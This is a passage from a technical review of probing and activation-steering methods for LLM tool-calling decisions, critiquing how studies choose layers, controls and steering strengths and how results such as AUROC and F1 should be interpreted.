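Picking the highest-scoring layer makes this worse. If 36 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would on average be about 2.1 standard errors too high. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. The test set should therefore not be used to choose the layer. A researcher can also resample the validation prompts with replacement a thousand times and record which layer scores highest each time. This gives a range of plausible best layers, which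 is more useful than a single number. Each resample should be used for all layers, since their errors tend to fall on the same prompts and partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

### Middle layer, last layer, or all of them

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* has no full layer curve, but on each of six models it does compare its probe on all layers joined with probes that read only the middle layer or only the last one. These are the AUROCs for tool necessity on the test tasks:

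| Model | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.936 |

The middle layer beats the last on four of the six models, but most of the gaps are small. By the formula above, each AUROC has a standard error of a little under 0.01, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because many test tasks share a template. The gaps for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B are therefore too small to rank the layers. The gaps for Qwen3-4B (0.023) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.028) are harder to attribute to chance, but the middle layer is better in one of these models and the last layer in the other, even though both belong to the same family.

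Two points per model are too few to locate a peak. The paper suggests that the signal "emerges early and persists through the network". The results are consistent with the signal persisting, but they can't show that it emerges early, because none of the single-layer probes read a layer before the midpoint.

Joining all layers worked best on every model, beating the better single layer by 0.024 to 0.033. The paper concludes that information about necessity is spread across the network. That may be right, but the gain could also arise because the best single layer wasn't tested. A layer at two thirds of the depth, for example, might have matched the joined probe.

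The other is the penalty. Suppose k layers all contain the same signal. A single-layer probe that needs weight a has a penalty proportional to a². The joined probe can put weight a/k on each copy, which reduces the penalty to k(a/k)² = a²/k. With 37 copies, the same λ gives a penalty 37 times smaller. The paper reports using λ = 10,000 throughout, which is close to the best value for the joined probes but may be too strong for the single-layer ones. Choosing λ separately for each probe would show how much of the gain remains.

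### An AUROC of 0.999

Wang and colleagues trained probes for tool necessity that were almost perfect at layer 18 of three Qwen2.5 models. The AUROC was 0.9994 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.9996 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.9989 for the largest, whose size the paper gives as both 7 and 8 billion. When they refitted the probes with randomly shuffled labels as a control, the AUROC fell to 0.498, 0.497 and 0.498.

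Shuffling the labels shows that the score depends on the real labels and doesn't come from an error in the evaluation code. It can't show what the probe uses to predict those labels, because shuffling removes any consistent difference between the two groups of prompts, whether or not it has to do with tools. Wang and colleagues built their prompts by filtering public datasets, including Alpaca (general instructions) and Natural Questions (search queries). If the filtering left the two groups with different wording, length or punctuation, a probe could score 0.999 using those differences alone.

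Results from the smallest model strongly suggest that the probe detects the type of request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this model never called a tool, even when they tried to steer it towards calling one, so its probe is very unlikely to have detected an intention to call. The probe could still have recognised requests that need a calculator or a search.

Scores this high also make it hard to compare layers. With 100 prompts in each group, an AUROC of 0.9996 means the probe misranks four of the 10,000 possible pairs of one prompt from each group. Harder prompts would make differences between layers clearer. Gong and colleagues' "write" and "discuss" pairs are a good example to follow, because the probe can't use length or topic to tell the two prompts apart.

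### Layer curves for wrong calls

In January 2026, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues published *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, which used probes to detect badly chosen tools. They tested three models and probed only the last layer. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* followed in August with curves over a range of layers. The curves peak in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the last layer isn't the best place to detect wrong calls.

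Each curve is an average over a group of models, and the shaded band shows how much the models differ from one another, not the uncertainty in any single model's peak. Two models with sharp peaks at different depths would average out to one broad hump.

The paper does include a baseline that needs no hidden states. It is the perplexity of the finished call, which is high when the model gave its own tokens a low probability:

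perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

T is the number of tokens in the call. As a warning sign, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with around 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion, below the probes in both groups. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* makes a similar comparison for predicting whether a task needs a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B answered 90.4% of tasks correctly when the probe was used to choose which tasks needed a tool, and 85.6% when the probability of the call-opening token was used instead. In both papers, the probe captures information that these simple summaries of the output miss.

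The researchers also tested probes on kinds of error missing from the training data. They trained on wrong values, missing parameters and broken syntax, tested on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types, then swapped the two groups. For many models, the probes' AUROC was above 0.75 in both directions, so the probes can't be relying entirely on features specific to one kind of error.

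Moving to a different dataset was harder. On 35,781 requests from Glaive, a large public collection of function calls, probes on five models with 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98. When probes for wrong argument values were trained on either Glaive or BFCL and tested on the other, AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75, at a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.6, and was about 0.10 lower in the earliest layers. Part of what the probes learn must therefore be specific to a dataset. The part that carries over is easiest to read near the middle of the network, and that peak is probably the more useful one for running the probe on new requests.

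The mix of errors can also make one model look easier to probe than another. Probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes 3, which other developers made from the same base model. The paper presents this as consistent with its finding that probes do better on general instruction-tuned models than on models tuned for tool use. But 37% of Llama's BFCL outputs had an argument of the wrong data type, compared with 5% of Hermes's, so a probe for Llama can do well by learning to recognise that one error.

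A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 or more can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes in later layers also flagged about 34% of correct calls from 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% of those from smaller models. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, the probe on a large model would catch 90 of them and also flag about 306 correct ones.

### The request or the choice

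A probe that predicts the right tool may be detecting the model's choice or the topic of the request. Wu and colleagues ran a series of tests to tell these apart. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states of a few example requests, then matched each new request to the tool whose average was closest by cosine similarity. This is a linear classifier, like logistic regression, but it has no weights to fit.

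They first compared it with a small text encoder, a model that turns text into a vector. The encoder received only the request, without the tool list or any hidden states from the model under study. On 995 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder found the correct tool 75% of the time. The last-layer hidden states scored 77% for Llama 3.1 8B, 72% for Gemma 3 4B and 43% for Qwen 3 4B. On BFCL, the encoder scored higher than all three.

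The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has had no instruction tuning, is another example. The correct tool could be identified from its hidden states for 75% of BFCL requests, but the model wrote the correct name for only 3%. High accuracy at identifying the correct tool from hidden states is therefore weak evidence that they encode the model's choice.

A better test keeps the request fixed and changes the model's answer. Wu and colleagues gave each MetaTool request to the model twice, with the same ten tools in a different order, and kept the requests where the answer changed. Suppose the model picks tool A with the first order and tool B with the second. A classifier that reads only the request has to name the same tool both times. If it names A, it matches the model's answer in the first run and the answer from the other order in the second. Across all the requests, it must therefore match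 the two equally often. A classifier that matches the model's own answer more often must be using something besides the request.

| Model | Layer | At the end of the prompt | After the opening of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | last | 172 to 75 | 176 to 70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 148 to 94 | 145 to 95 |
| Qwen 3 4B | last | 76 to 76 | 130 to 73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24 | 84 to 84 | 128 to 77 |
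| Llama 3.1 8B | last | 92 to 80 | 101 to 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 78 to 71 | 98 to 81 |

In each cell, the first number counts matches with the model's own answer, and the second counts matches with its answer under the other order. The middle layers come from the paper's steering experiments.

At the end of the prompt, Gemma's last layer clearly follows the model's answer, Qwen's doesn't follow it at all, and Llama's surplus is too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues had also set a stricter rule in advance, requiring the surplus to persist when the model's answer came later in the list than the alternative, because a readout might only be tracking positions in the list. Gemma's last layer passed (57 to 31), but its layer 20 did not (57 to 39, which could be chance), and neither did any layer tested in the other two models.

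Qwen's layer 24 passed the rule once the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the prompt and read the hidden state after it. They tried this only after seeing the first results, so it needs repeating. A plausible explanation is that Qwen hasn't yet selected a tool name at the end of the ordinary prompt. Its last-layer similarities to the ten tools were almost tied there, with a typical gap of 0.0003 between the top two, compared with 0.063 in Gemma. If so, a layer sweep at the last prompt token would compare a model that has nearly selected a tool with one that hasn't.

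Deleting a tool gives more evidence that the hidden state depends on the tool list. Wu and colleagues took one request for each of 15 tools and removed the requested tool from the list. In 35 cases across the three models, the model then chose another tool from the list. The last-layer hidden state after the deletion identified the replacement in 22 of these cases, compared with seven for the state before the deletion. The counts are small, but the request was the same in both runs, so the request alone can't explain the difference.

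Another way to rule out topic is to use requests that all share one. Every tool in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, handles tasks such as bookings and cancellations. Wu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict the next call from the hidden state just before the model wrote the tool's name. With five to nine tools to choose from, it was right 61% of the time for Gemma 3 4B and up to 89% for Qwen 3 14B. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 8% to 25%, and probes trained on random numbers instead of hidden states scored 18% to 42%. When they replaced the tool names with two sets of meaningless tags, a probe trained on one set worked equally well on the other, so it can't have been relying on the names.

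This shows that the probe reads more than a broad topic, but a request's wording can still indicate the tool within a topic. For example, "cancel my flight" and "change my seat" are both about air travel but point to different tools. Neither control measures how well a text encoder would do on the same conversations. The test sets were also small, with 24 to 59 calls, and the split was balanced by tool but not grouped by conversation, so calls from the same conversation could appear in both training and test data.

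A confound in the same paper shows how easily a benchmark's construction can inflate a result. Wrong calls tend to have a small gap between the two most similar tools, and on BFCL this gap predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. Wu and colleagues then found that checking whether at least two tools in the list had example requests predicted errors nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Where only one tool had example requests, the other tools' averages came from their written descriptions, which made the gap wide, and those lists happened to produce almost no errors. Among the remaining lists, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this confound, because the pattern in the data was real.

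### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more demanding control than shuffled labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its hidden state. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "dog" might have tag 17 in every training and test sentence.

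With ordinary shuffling there is nothing to learn, so every probe scores at chance on new examples. A control task does have a rule, but one with no linguistic meaning, and a probe can learn it only by recognising the words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have mostly memorised which word has which tag. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on the second, but those on the second were much more selective.

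A version for tool calls could use task templates in place of words. The tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* come from 15 generators with three difficulty levels each, which makes 45 groups. A researcher could label a random half of the groups "tool" and the rest "no tool", fit a probe at every layer, and test it on new tasks from the same groups. A high score would mean that the probe can easily recognise the group from that layer. If these scores peaked at the same layer as the scores for the real labels, the real peak might only show where templates are easiest to tell apart. The researcher should repeat the random assignment several times, because some assignments will happen to resemble the real labels.

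That paper also trains a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether Qwen3-4B could solve them, and uses each probe to decide when the model should call a tool. At one setting, the model answered 84.8% of tasks correctly with 0.456 calls per task using the necessity probe, and 82.2% with 0.469 using the difficulty probe. Measuring necessity on the model itself seems to help a little, but difficulty alone gave most of the benefit. According to the paper, its results do not show that the necessity probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

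### Which controls belong on the curve

Most studies run their controls only at the layer they have already chosen, so the controls can't affect that choice. Running control tasks at every layer takes little extra work, because the hidden states are already on disk and only the labels change. The control scores can then be plotted with the probe's scores, and the layer with the largest gap between the two curves is a better candidate than the one with the highest probe score.

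A text encoder's score doesn't depend on the layer, so it is a horizontal line on the plot. The encoder needs the same training and test prompts as the probes. If the probes' whole curve lies below the line, the peak marks the layer where the content of the request is easiest to extract, and there is no reason to think the model decides there. If only some layers rise above the line by more than the error bars, those are the layers worth studying.

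Tests on a second dataset and with a reordered tool list need new passes through the model, so a researcher may want to run them on only a handful of candidate layers. They are worth running because the layers that do best on them can differ from the layers with the best ordinary score. The wrong-call probes transferred best around the middle of the network, whereas Gemma's last layer passed the reordering test and its layer 20 failed. For a probe that predicts whether the model will call a tool, the equivalent of reordering is a small change to the request, such as replacing "write" with "discuss", that flips the model's decision.

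How many of these controls are necessary depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to avoid needless tool calls may not care whether the probe reads the model's own estimate of its ability or just the length of the numbers in the question, as long as it works on real users' requests. If a text encoder does as well, the developer can use that instead of the hidden states. Someone who wants to know where a model decides whether to call a tool, or whether Qwen decides later than Llama, needs the full set of controls. Comparing the two models also requires using the same prompts, the same kind of label and an equivalent token position, and choosing the penalty separately for each model.

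## Changing the decision by adding a direction to the hidden state

A probe reads the hidden state without changing it. To change what the model does, researchers often add a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is usually the mean hidden state for calls minus the mean for no-calls. The steering strength α sets how far the hidden state moves along v, and a negative α moves it away from a call. All later layers then use h′ instead of h.

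In the toy example from the first section, v was (1.33, 0). Adding it to the no-call state (0, 1) gives (1.33, 1), and the probe's p rises from 0.12 to 0.66. But adding αv always changes the probe's total by αw·v, even if no later layer uses that direction, so we have to check the model's output to tell whether steering works.

### Which tokens, how often and how hard

The formula doesn't specify which tokens to change. Wang and colleagues change only the last prompt token, and only once, so the change affects later tokens only through their attention to that token. Chen and colleagues add the vector at every token. Esakkiraja and colleagues add it both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes, so if the model reasons for 500 tokens, they add the vector 500 times during that reasoning. They also keep adding it after the model has opened a call and is filling in the arguments,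 which may be one way that strong steering spoils a call's format.

Adding the same direction to the hidden state on every request can raise or lower the overall tool-call rate, but it can't raise the rate for some requests and lower it for others. Doing that requires a rule for telling the requests apart, which a probe can provide.

Values of α are not comparable between papers. Chen and colleagues keep v at its natural length, so α = 1 moves a state by the whole gap between the prompts most likely and least likely to lead to a call. Esakkiraja and colleagues also keep the natural length but go up to α = 12, and up to 30 in one setting where the hidden states are much larger. This probably takes the states well outside the range the model produces on its own. Wang and colleagues rescale each vector to length 1, so a given α moves a state by the same distance regardless of the gap between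 the groups.

### ASA, from prompt to push

Wang and colleagues' method, ASA (short for Activation Steering Adapter), uses a probe to decide whether to push and in which direction. For "What is 4,817 × 926?" on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it works like this:

1. The software takes the last prompt token's hidden state h at layer 18.
2. A linear classifier, the router, assigns the request to one of four domains: maths, code, search or translation. Here it should choose maths.
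3. The maths domain has its own linear probe, which gives a probability p that the request needs a tool.
4. The software adds the maths vector to β times a global vector computed over all domains. Both have length 1, and β sets the weight of the global one.
5. A gate g is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 in between.
6. The software replaces h once, and the model then writes its answer as usual.

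In one line:

h′ = h + g × α × (v_maths + β v_global)

With τ = 0.7, for example, the method pushes the model towards a tool call when p = 0.9, away from one when p = 0.2, and in neither direction when p = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues computed the vectors from 320 prompts that they kept separate from the training data for the router and probes. Each vector is the difference of means between requests that need a tool and requests that don't, regardless of what the model did with them.

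Adding the vector with α = 1 raised the score of the tag that opens a call by 0.84 on average, and subtracting it lowered the score by 0.94. A random vector of the same length changed the score by only −0.05, which suggests that the direction matters. At α = 0.25 the rise was 0.21, so the effect is close to proportional to α. If it stayed proportional up to α = 4, the strength in the main experiment, the tag's score would rise by about 3.3, which multiplies its odds by about 28. The model would still open a call only where that rise put the tag's score above that of the best ordinary token.

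### What each part of ASA contributes

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASA raised recall, the share of tool-necessary requests on which the model made a call, from 0.115 to 0.354. The false positive rate fell from 0.146 to 0.052. F1, which combines recall with the share of calls that were needed, rose from 0.18 to 0.50:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The table converts the published rates into counts for a test set of 96 requests that need a tool and 96 that don't. "Usable" calls are needed calls that also pass the paper's checks on format, tool name and arguments.

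| Version (α = 4) | Needed calls | Usable calls | False calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 10 | 14 | 0.18 |
| Full ASA | 34 | 27 | 5 | 0.50 |
| No gate, always push towards a call | 35 | 28 | 48 | 0.39 |
| Correct domain supplied | 34 | 27 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Global vector only | 38 | 31 | 8 | 0.54 |
| Domain vector only | 12 | 11 | 21 | 0.19 |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 32 | 11 | 0.55 |
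| Random direction | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.18 |

The gate is the most important part of ASA. Without it, the vector adds 24 needed calls and 34 false ones, and the false positive rate is 0.50. The direction alone therefore doesn't favour requests that need a tool, and ASA's selectivity comes from the probe.

The case for domain vectors is weak. Wang and colleagues introduced them because the domains' vectors point in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.03 (search and translation) to 0.42 (code and translation). But the model made more needed calls and more usable calls with either the global vector alone or a mismatched domain vector than with full ASA. It also made a few more false calls with each, and with 96 requests per group, the differences are too small to rank the three versions. Someone building such a system could reasonably start with one global vector and a gate.

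Full ASA still misses 62 of the 96 needed calls, even though the paper's probe for tool necessity has an AUROC of 0.9996 on this model. If the domain probes are nearly as accurate, the gate opens for almost all of these requests, and the added direction is too weak to change the first tokens. In that case, writing the opening tag directly whenever the probe is confident would recover most of the missing calls, though it wouldn't guarantee valid arguments.

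Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave a higher F1 of 0.57, but it also made the model call a tool on 46% of the requests that didn't need one. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised recall to only 0.21 and increased the false positive rate to 0.27.

Wang and colleagues say they chose α for Qwen2.5-1.5B on validation data. They also report test results for five values of α, and the one they chose, 4, has the best test F1. Choosing on the test set would have gained little, because F1 was 0.497 at α = 3 and 0.504 at α = 4. However, 4 was the largest value they tried, so the best α may be higher.

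The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model are less reliable. Each domain's score is the best F1 from a sweep over α, apparently on the test set itself, while the unsteered model is scored only once. Some of the rise in overall F1 from 0.58 to 0.80 probably comes from this selection. The false positive rate for maths, 0.0013, also looks wrong. The overall recall and accuracy fit a test set of the same size as Qwen's, where even one false call among 96 requests would give a rate of 0.0104.

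### A nearly perfect probe and no calls

The same method produced no calls on Qwen2.5-0.5B, despite the probe's AUROC of 0.9994. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, it raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.64 at a deeper layer with α = 3.

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering can strengthen an existing ability to call tools but can't create one. This is plausible, since raising the opening tag's score by 3 doesn't change the decision if the tag is 10 behind. But a stronger push or another layer might have worked. Measuring the change in the tag's score in the small model, as they report for the 1.5B model, would help to separate these explanations. If the vector raises the score there too, the direction works but the tag starts too far behind. If it doesn't, the later layers aren't using the direction.

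In both cases the AUROC gives no warning, since it can be almost perfect where steering does nothing.

### Reversing individual decisions

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested steering on reasoning models by counting reversed decisions. For each combination of model and problem collection, they took 100 held-out problems on which the model had called a tool and subtracted the vector, then took 100 on which it hadn't and added it. These are the results at the highest strengths, with reasoning switched on:

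| Model and problems | α | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. GLM seems far easier to steer on BFCL than on When2Call, but the steering strengths also differ, so we can't tell from the table whether the problems cause the gap.

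As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task whose hidden states were of similar size. This vector reversed no decisions in any model or collection, which is good evidence that the direction matters and that the reversals aren't just caused by a large disturbance or random sampling.

Steering can reverse a decision without improving it. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it can't play songs, but with steering, its reasoning ends in a call that sets the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how the reasoning changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on 58 of the induced calls, and they classified 53 of those as cases where the steered model invented facts, default values or user intentions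 to justify the call.

Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, steering at the same strength without reasoning suppressed 18% of calls and induced 29%. This may be because steering acts on every reasoning token, so a model that writes more is steered more. Applying the vector only at the last prompt token, with reasoning on and off, would test this.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng and colleagues got much higher rates with a different vector, the weights of the probe that predicts whether the model will call a tool. They applied it only to requests the model had handled wrongly, steering towards the right decision. On arithmetic, this corrected 94.5% to 100% of the errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, it corrected at least 97%, except in cases where Qwen3-8B had failed to make a needed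 call, of which it corrected 66%.

The researchers tried several strengths to get these rates, and they needed to know the right decision to choose the sign. The rates therefore show that the decision can be moved, not that the method would work on new requests. By contrast, ASA used a vector based on need, and the model still failed to make most of the needed calls. The direction for need may be a poor one to push along, as the near-zero cosines in late layers would suggest. But the models and strengths also differ, so a fair test would compare both vectors at equal length in one model.

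### Turning the call rate up and down

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues steered five models with vectors based on the log-probability of opening a tool call. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Without steering, call rates ranged from 7% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for the largest Qwen3 model. With steering at α = −2, all five stopped calling tools. At α = +2, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 82% of questions, and the other four did so on every question.

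The vector also works for tools that weren't used to compute it. The researchers computed it with a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter available, then tested it on Qwen3-4B with six other tools, including a translator and an email sender. At α = −2, it lowered the opening token's log-probability by 20 to 27, which makes a call at least several hundred million times less likely. For five of the six tools, it was more effective than a vector of equal length computed from requests for that tool.

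The useful strength has an upper limit. At α = +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in the setting where it was already most likely to call its tool. At high strengths, Gemma and gpt-oss-20b also called tools that don't exist. The opening token's probability can keep rising after the calls have stopped working, so a developer should count valid calls when choosing α.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the extra calls help by giving the models a working web search and 200 questions from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions about people, places and other subjects. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 0.29 without searches to 0.56 with about 1.1 searches per question. In a comparison of all five models, accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 without searches, and peak accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. That comparison includes Qwen3-4B, so its upper figure of 0.52 doesn't quite agree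 with the earlier 0.56, although a difference of 0.04 is only about one standard error for 200 questions.

The 0.56 is also the best result from a sweep on the evaluation questions, which biases it slightly upward. More importantly, the questions came from the 10% of PopQA questions with the least-known subjects, where searching nearly always makes sense. At 1.1 searches per question, a rule that always searches might do just as well.

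Chen and colleagues have some evidence that steering adds calls selectively. On questions covering the full range of popularity, the new calls went mostly to obscure subjects, which the model is less likely to have learned about. This can hold only at moderate strengths, since a model that calls a tool on every question is not selective. It would be useful to compare steering with adding a constant to the opening token's score, which also moves the call rate smoothly from zero to one and requires no choice of layer. Steering would be worth the extra trouble if the model answered more questions correctly with it at the same call rate.

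Two variations on the formula show how the direction relates to the decision. Clamping sets the hidden state's component along v to a fixed value c, and ablation removes that component, which is the same as setting c to zero:

h′ = h + (c − h·u)u, where u = v / |v|

Ablating the direction, which sets the hidden state's component along it to zero, raised the tool-call rate from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma. The component is negative on average in both models, so setting it to zero increases it on average and pushes the model towards a call. Ablation is therefore not a neutral test of whether a behaviour depends on a direction.

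Clamping varied Gemma's rate from 1% to 100%, but raised Qwen3-4B's only to 16% at three standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping discards differences between questions that adding a vector preserves. A smaller push may also explain part of the weaker effect on Qwen3-4B, because α = +2 adds twice the gap between the two extreme groups, which could easily be more than three standard deviations.

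### Reading a layer and writing somewhere else

A probe can also control the decision without a steering vector. Cheng and colleagues did this with their probe for tool necessity, in a method called guided decoding. If the probe predicts that the model needs the tool, the software forces the token that opens a call. Otherwise it blocks that token. The table shows how often the model's action disagreed with its measured need on held-out questions. The "never call" column gives the mismatch for a model that never calls a tool, which equals the share of questions in the full dataset that need one.

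| Model and questions | Unguided | Never call | Guided by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 14.4% | 9.42% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 26.3% | 19.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 40.6% | 14.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 27.9% | 15.85% |

Removing the calculator would have achieved most of the drop in mismatch from 41.58% to 9.42%, since that alone would have reduced it to about 14%. The Llama results are stronger evidence for the probe. Guided decoding overrides the model's choice, so the remaining mismatch is essentially the probe's own error rate, and reducing it would require a better probe rather than better steering.

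Probe&Prefill, the method in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, changes the text rather than the hidden state. It uses a probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response. If the probability of needing a tool is below a threshold, that sentence is about solving the task directly. Otherwise, it is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the response, but it can still do something else. Raising the threshold prevents more tool calls but risks skipping needed ones. The paper's description mistakenly reverses this effect.

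The method cut tool calls by 38%, or 0.48 per task, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A prompt telling the models that tools are expensive saved almost as many calls, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe reduced accuracy less because it cut calls mainly on tasks that didn't need them, saving 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task. On a separate benchmark of questions that require searching, the method reduced search calls by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

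The opening sentence had only a partial effect on the Llama models. A stricter version, in which the software writes the beginning of the tool call or final answer, worked better. This method is close to guided decoding. The probe was accurate on both Llama models, so it did not cause the opening sentence's weaker effect.

The layer to read and the place to intervene are therefore separate choices. ASA does both at the layer with the best probe AUROC. Guided decoding and Probe&Prefill read hidden states but change the output, so their layer only has to be good for reading. A steering method could also read at one layer and add its vector at another. The vector should then come from the hidden states of the second layer, because the same direction can have a different effect at a different layer.

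The software can read the hidden state at layer 15 and add the vector at layer 22 in a single pass through the model. If it reads at layer 22 and adds the vector at layer 15, it has to recompute from layer 15 upward. This takes little computation when only the last prompt token is changed, because no earlier token attends to it and only that token needs recomputing. A method that adds the vector at every token would have to recompute the whole prompt from that layer.

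## Choosing the layer to intervene at

A steering vector has to change what the later layers do, so the layer where a probe is most accurate may be a poor place to add the vector. Papers on tool calling have used four rules to choose the layer for an intervention, two of which involve no steering.

Wang and colleagues choose the layer with the highest probe AUROC on validation prompts. Qi, Tang and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026) choose the earliest layer whose probe is almost as accurate as the best one. Chen, Siu and colleagues (*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, 2026) steer at every layer and choose the point where the number of tool calls stops falling sharply. In their August paper on call rates, Chen and colleagues look for layers where steering has a large and steady effect on the log-probability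 of the token that opens a call.

| Paper | Rule | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Highest AUROC | 23 of 32 (an 8B Llama) |
| Qi and colleagues | Earliest layer within 0.2 points of the best accuracy, median of five seeds | 20 of 32 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Chen and colleagues, July | Elbow of the tool-call curve under steering | 16 of 32 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Chen and colleagues, August | Large, steady change in log-probability | 22 of 36 (Qwen3-4B) |

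The three choices for Llama models of the same size differ by up to seven layers, more than a fifth of the network. The papers also use different prompts, labels and interventions, so their rules for choosing a layer may not explain the whole difference.

### Rules that use only a probe

Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC takes little compute, but probes for tool necessity are often so accurate that the layers' scores barely differ. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, the probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.9989, yet Wang and colleagues steered at layer 21. If they followed their own rule, layer 21's AUROC was higher by at most 0.0011. With 100 prompts in each group, a single badly ranked prompt could account for that whole difference. The paper attributes the move to layer 21 to the model's size, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

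Wang and colleagues also argue against choosing a layer too near either end. In their view, an early edit comes before the model has formed a stable representation of the request, and a late one has less room to change the output. Both points are plausible, but the paper reports steering at only one layer per model, so its results can't test them or show that layer 18 steers Qwen2.5-1.5B better than layer 14 or 22 would. In the 0.5B model, the AUROC at layer 18 was almost perfect, yet the model made no tool calls.

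Qi and colleagues study tool hallucination, in which a model calls the wrong tool or makes up arguments. They found it was much more common when the tool list conflicted with the model's habits, for example when a weather tool had an unfamiliar name. Their probes use the last prompt token to predict whether this conflict is present. They fitted the probes with five random seeds, each with its own split of the data. For each seed, they picked the earliest layer whose validation accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the best, and then used the median of the five layers.

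For Llama 3.1 8B, the median chosen layer was 20, with a range of 19 to 21 across seeds. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the range was 17 to 21. Publishing the range helps show how much the choice depends on the split. Preferring the earliest layer also makes sense for an intervention, since it leaves more layers to process the change.

However, the 0.2-point margin is narrow compared with the variation in accuracy between splits, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points across the models. Neighbouring layers share many of their errors, but two layers 0.4 points apart on one split could still be equally good. The median probably steadies the choice more than the margin does.

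Qi and colleagues don't add a vector to the hidden state. When the probe's conflict score P is above 0.6, they make a few layers around the chosen one (19 to 21 in Llama) attend more strongly to the tool names and descriptions:

new attention score = old attention score + 1.8 × (P − 0.6) / 0.4

With P = 0.8, this adds 0.9, which multiplies the weight of those tokens by about 2.5 before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. On BFCL, Llama chose a wrong or unavailable tool for 9.4% of requests, down from 18.4%. The paper reports that using the correct layers was essential. This is some support for choosing a layer by probe, but only for this kind of intervention. Stronger attention brings in more of the tool definitions regardless of their direction, whereas a steering vector works only if later layers use the direction it adds.

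### Rules that use the effect of steering

In the July paper, Chen and colleagues had models write each step of their work under a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The steering vector is the average hidden state at the marker that opens a reasoning heading minus the average at the marker that opens a tool heading. Adding it at these markers makes tool calls less likely. They tried steering at every layer with α = 1 and plotted the average number of calls per query. The average dropped sharply as the steering layer moved into the middle of the network, then levelled off. They chose the layer at the bend, or elbow, of the curve. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 16, with 0.70 calls per query.

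This rule has a clear advantage over a probe because it measures the behaviour a developer wants to change. But locating an elbow takes some judgement, and if the curve bends gently, two people could choose layers that are several apart.

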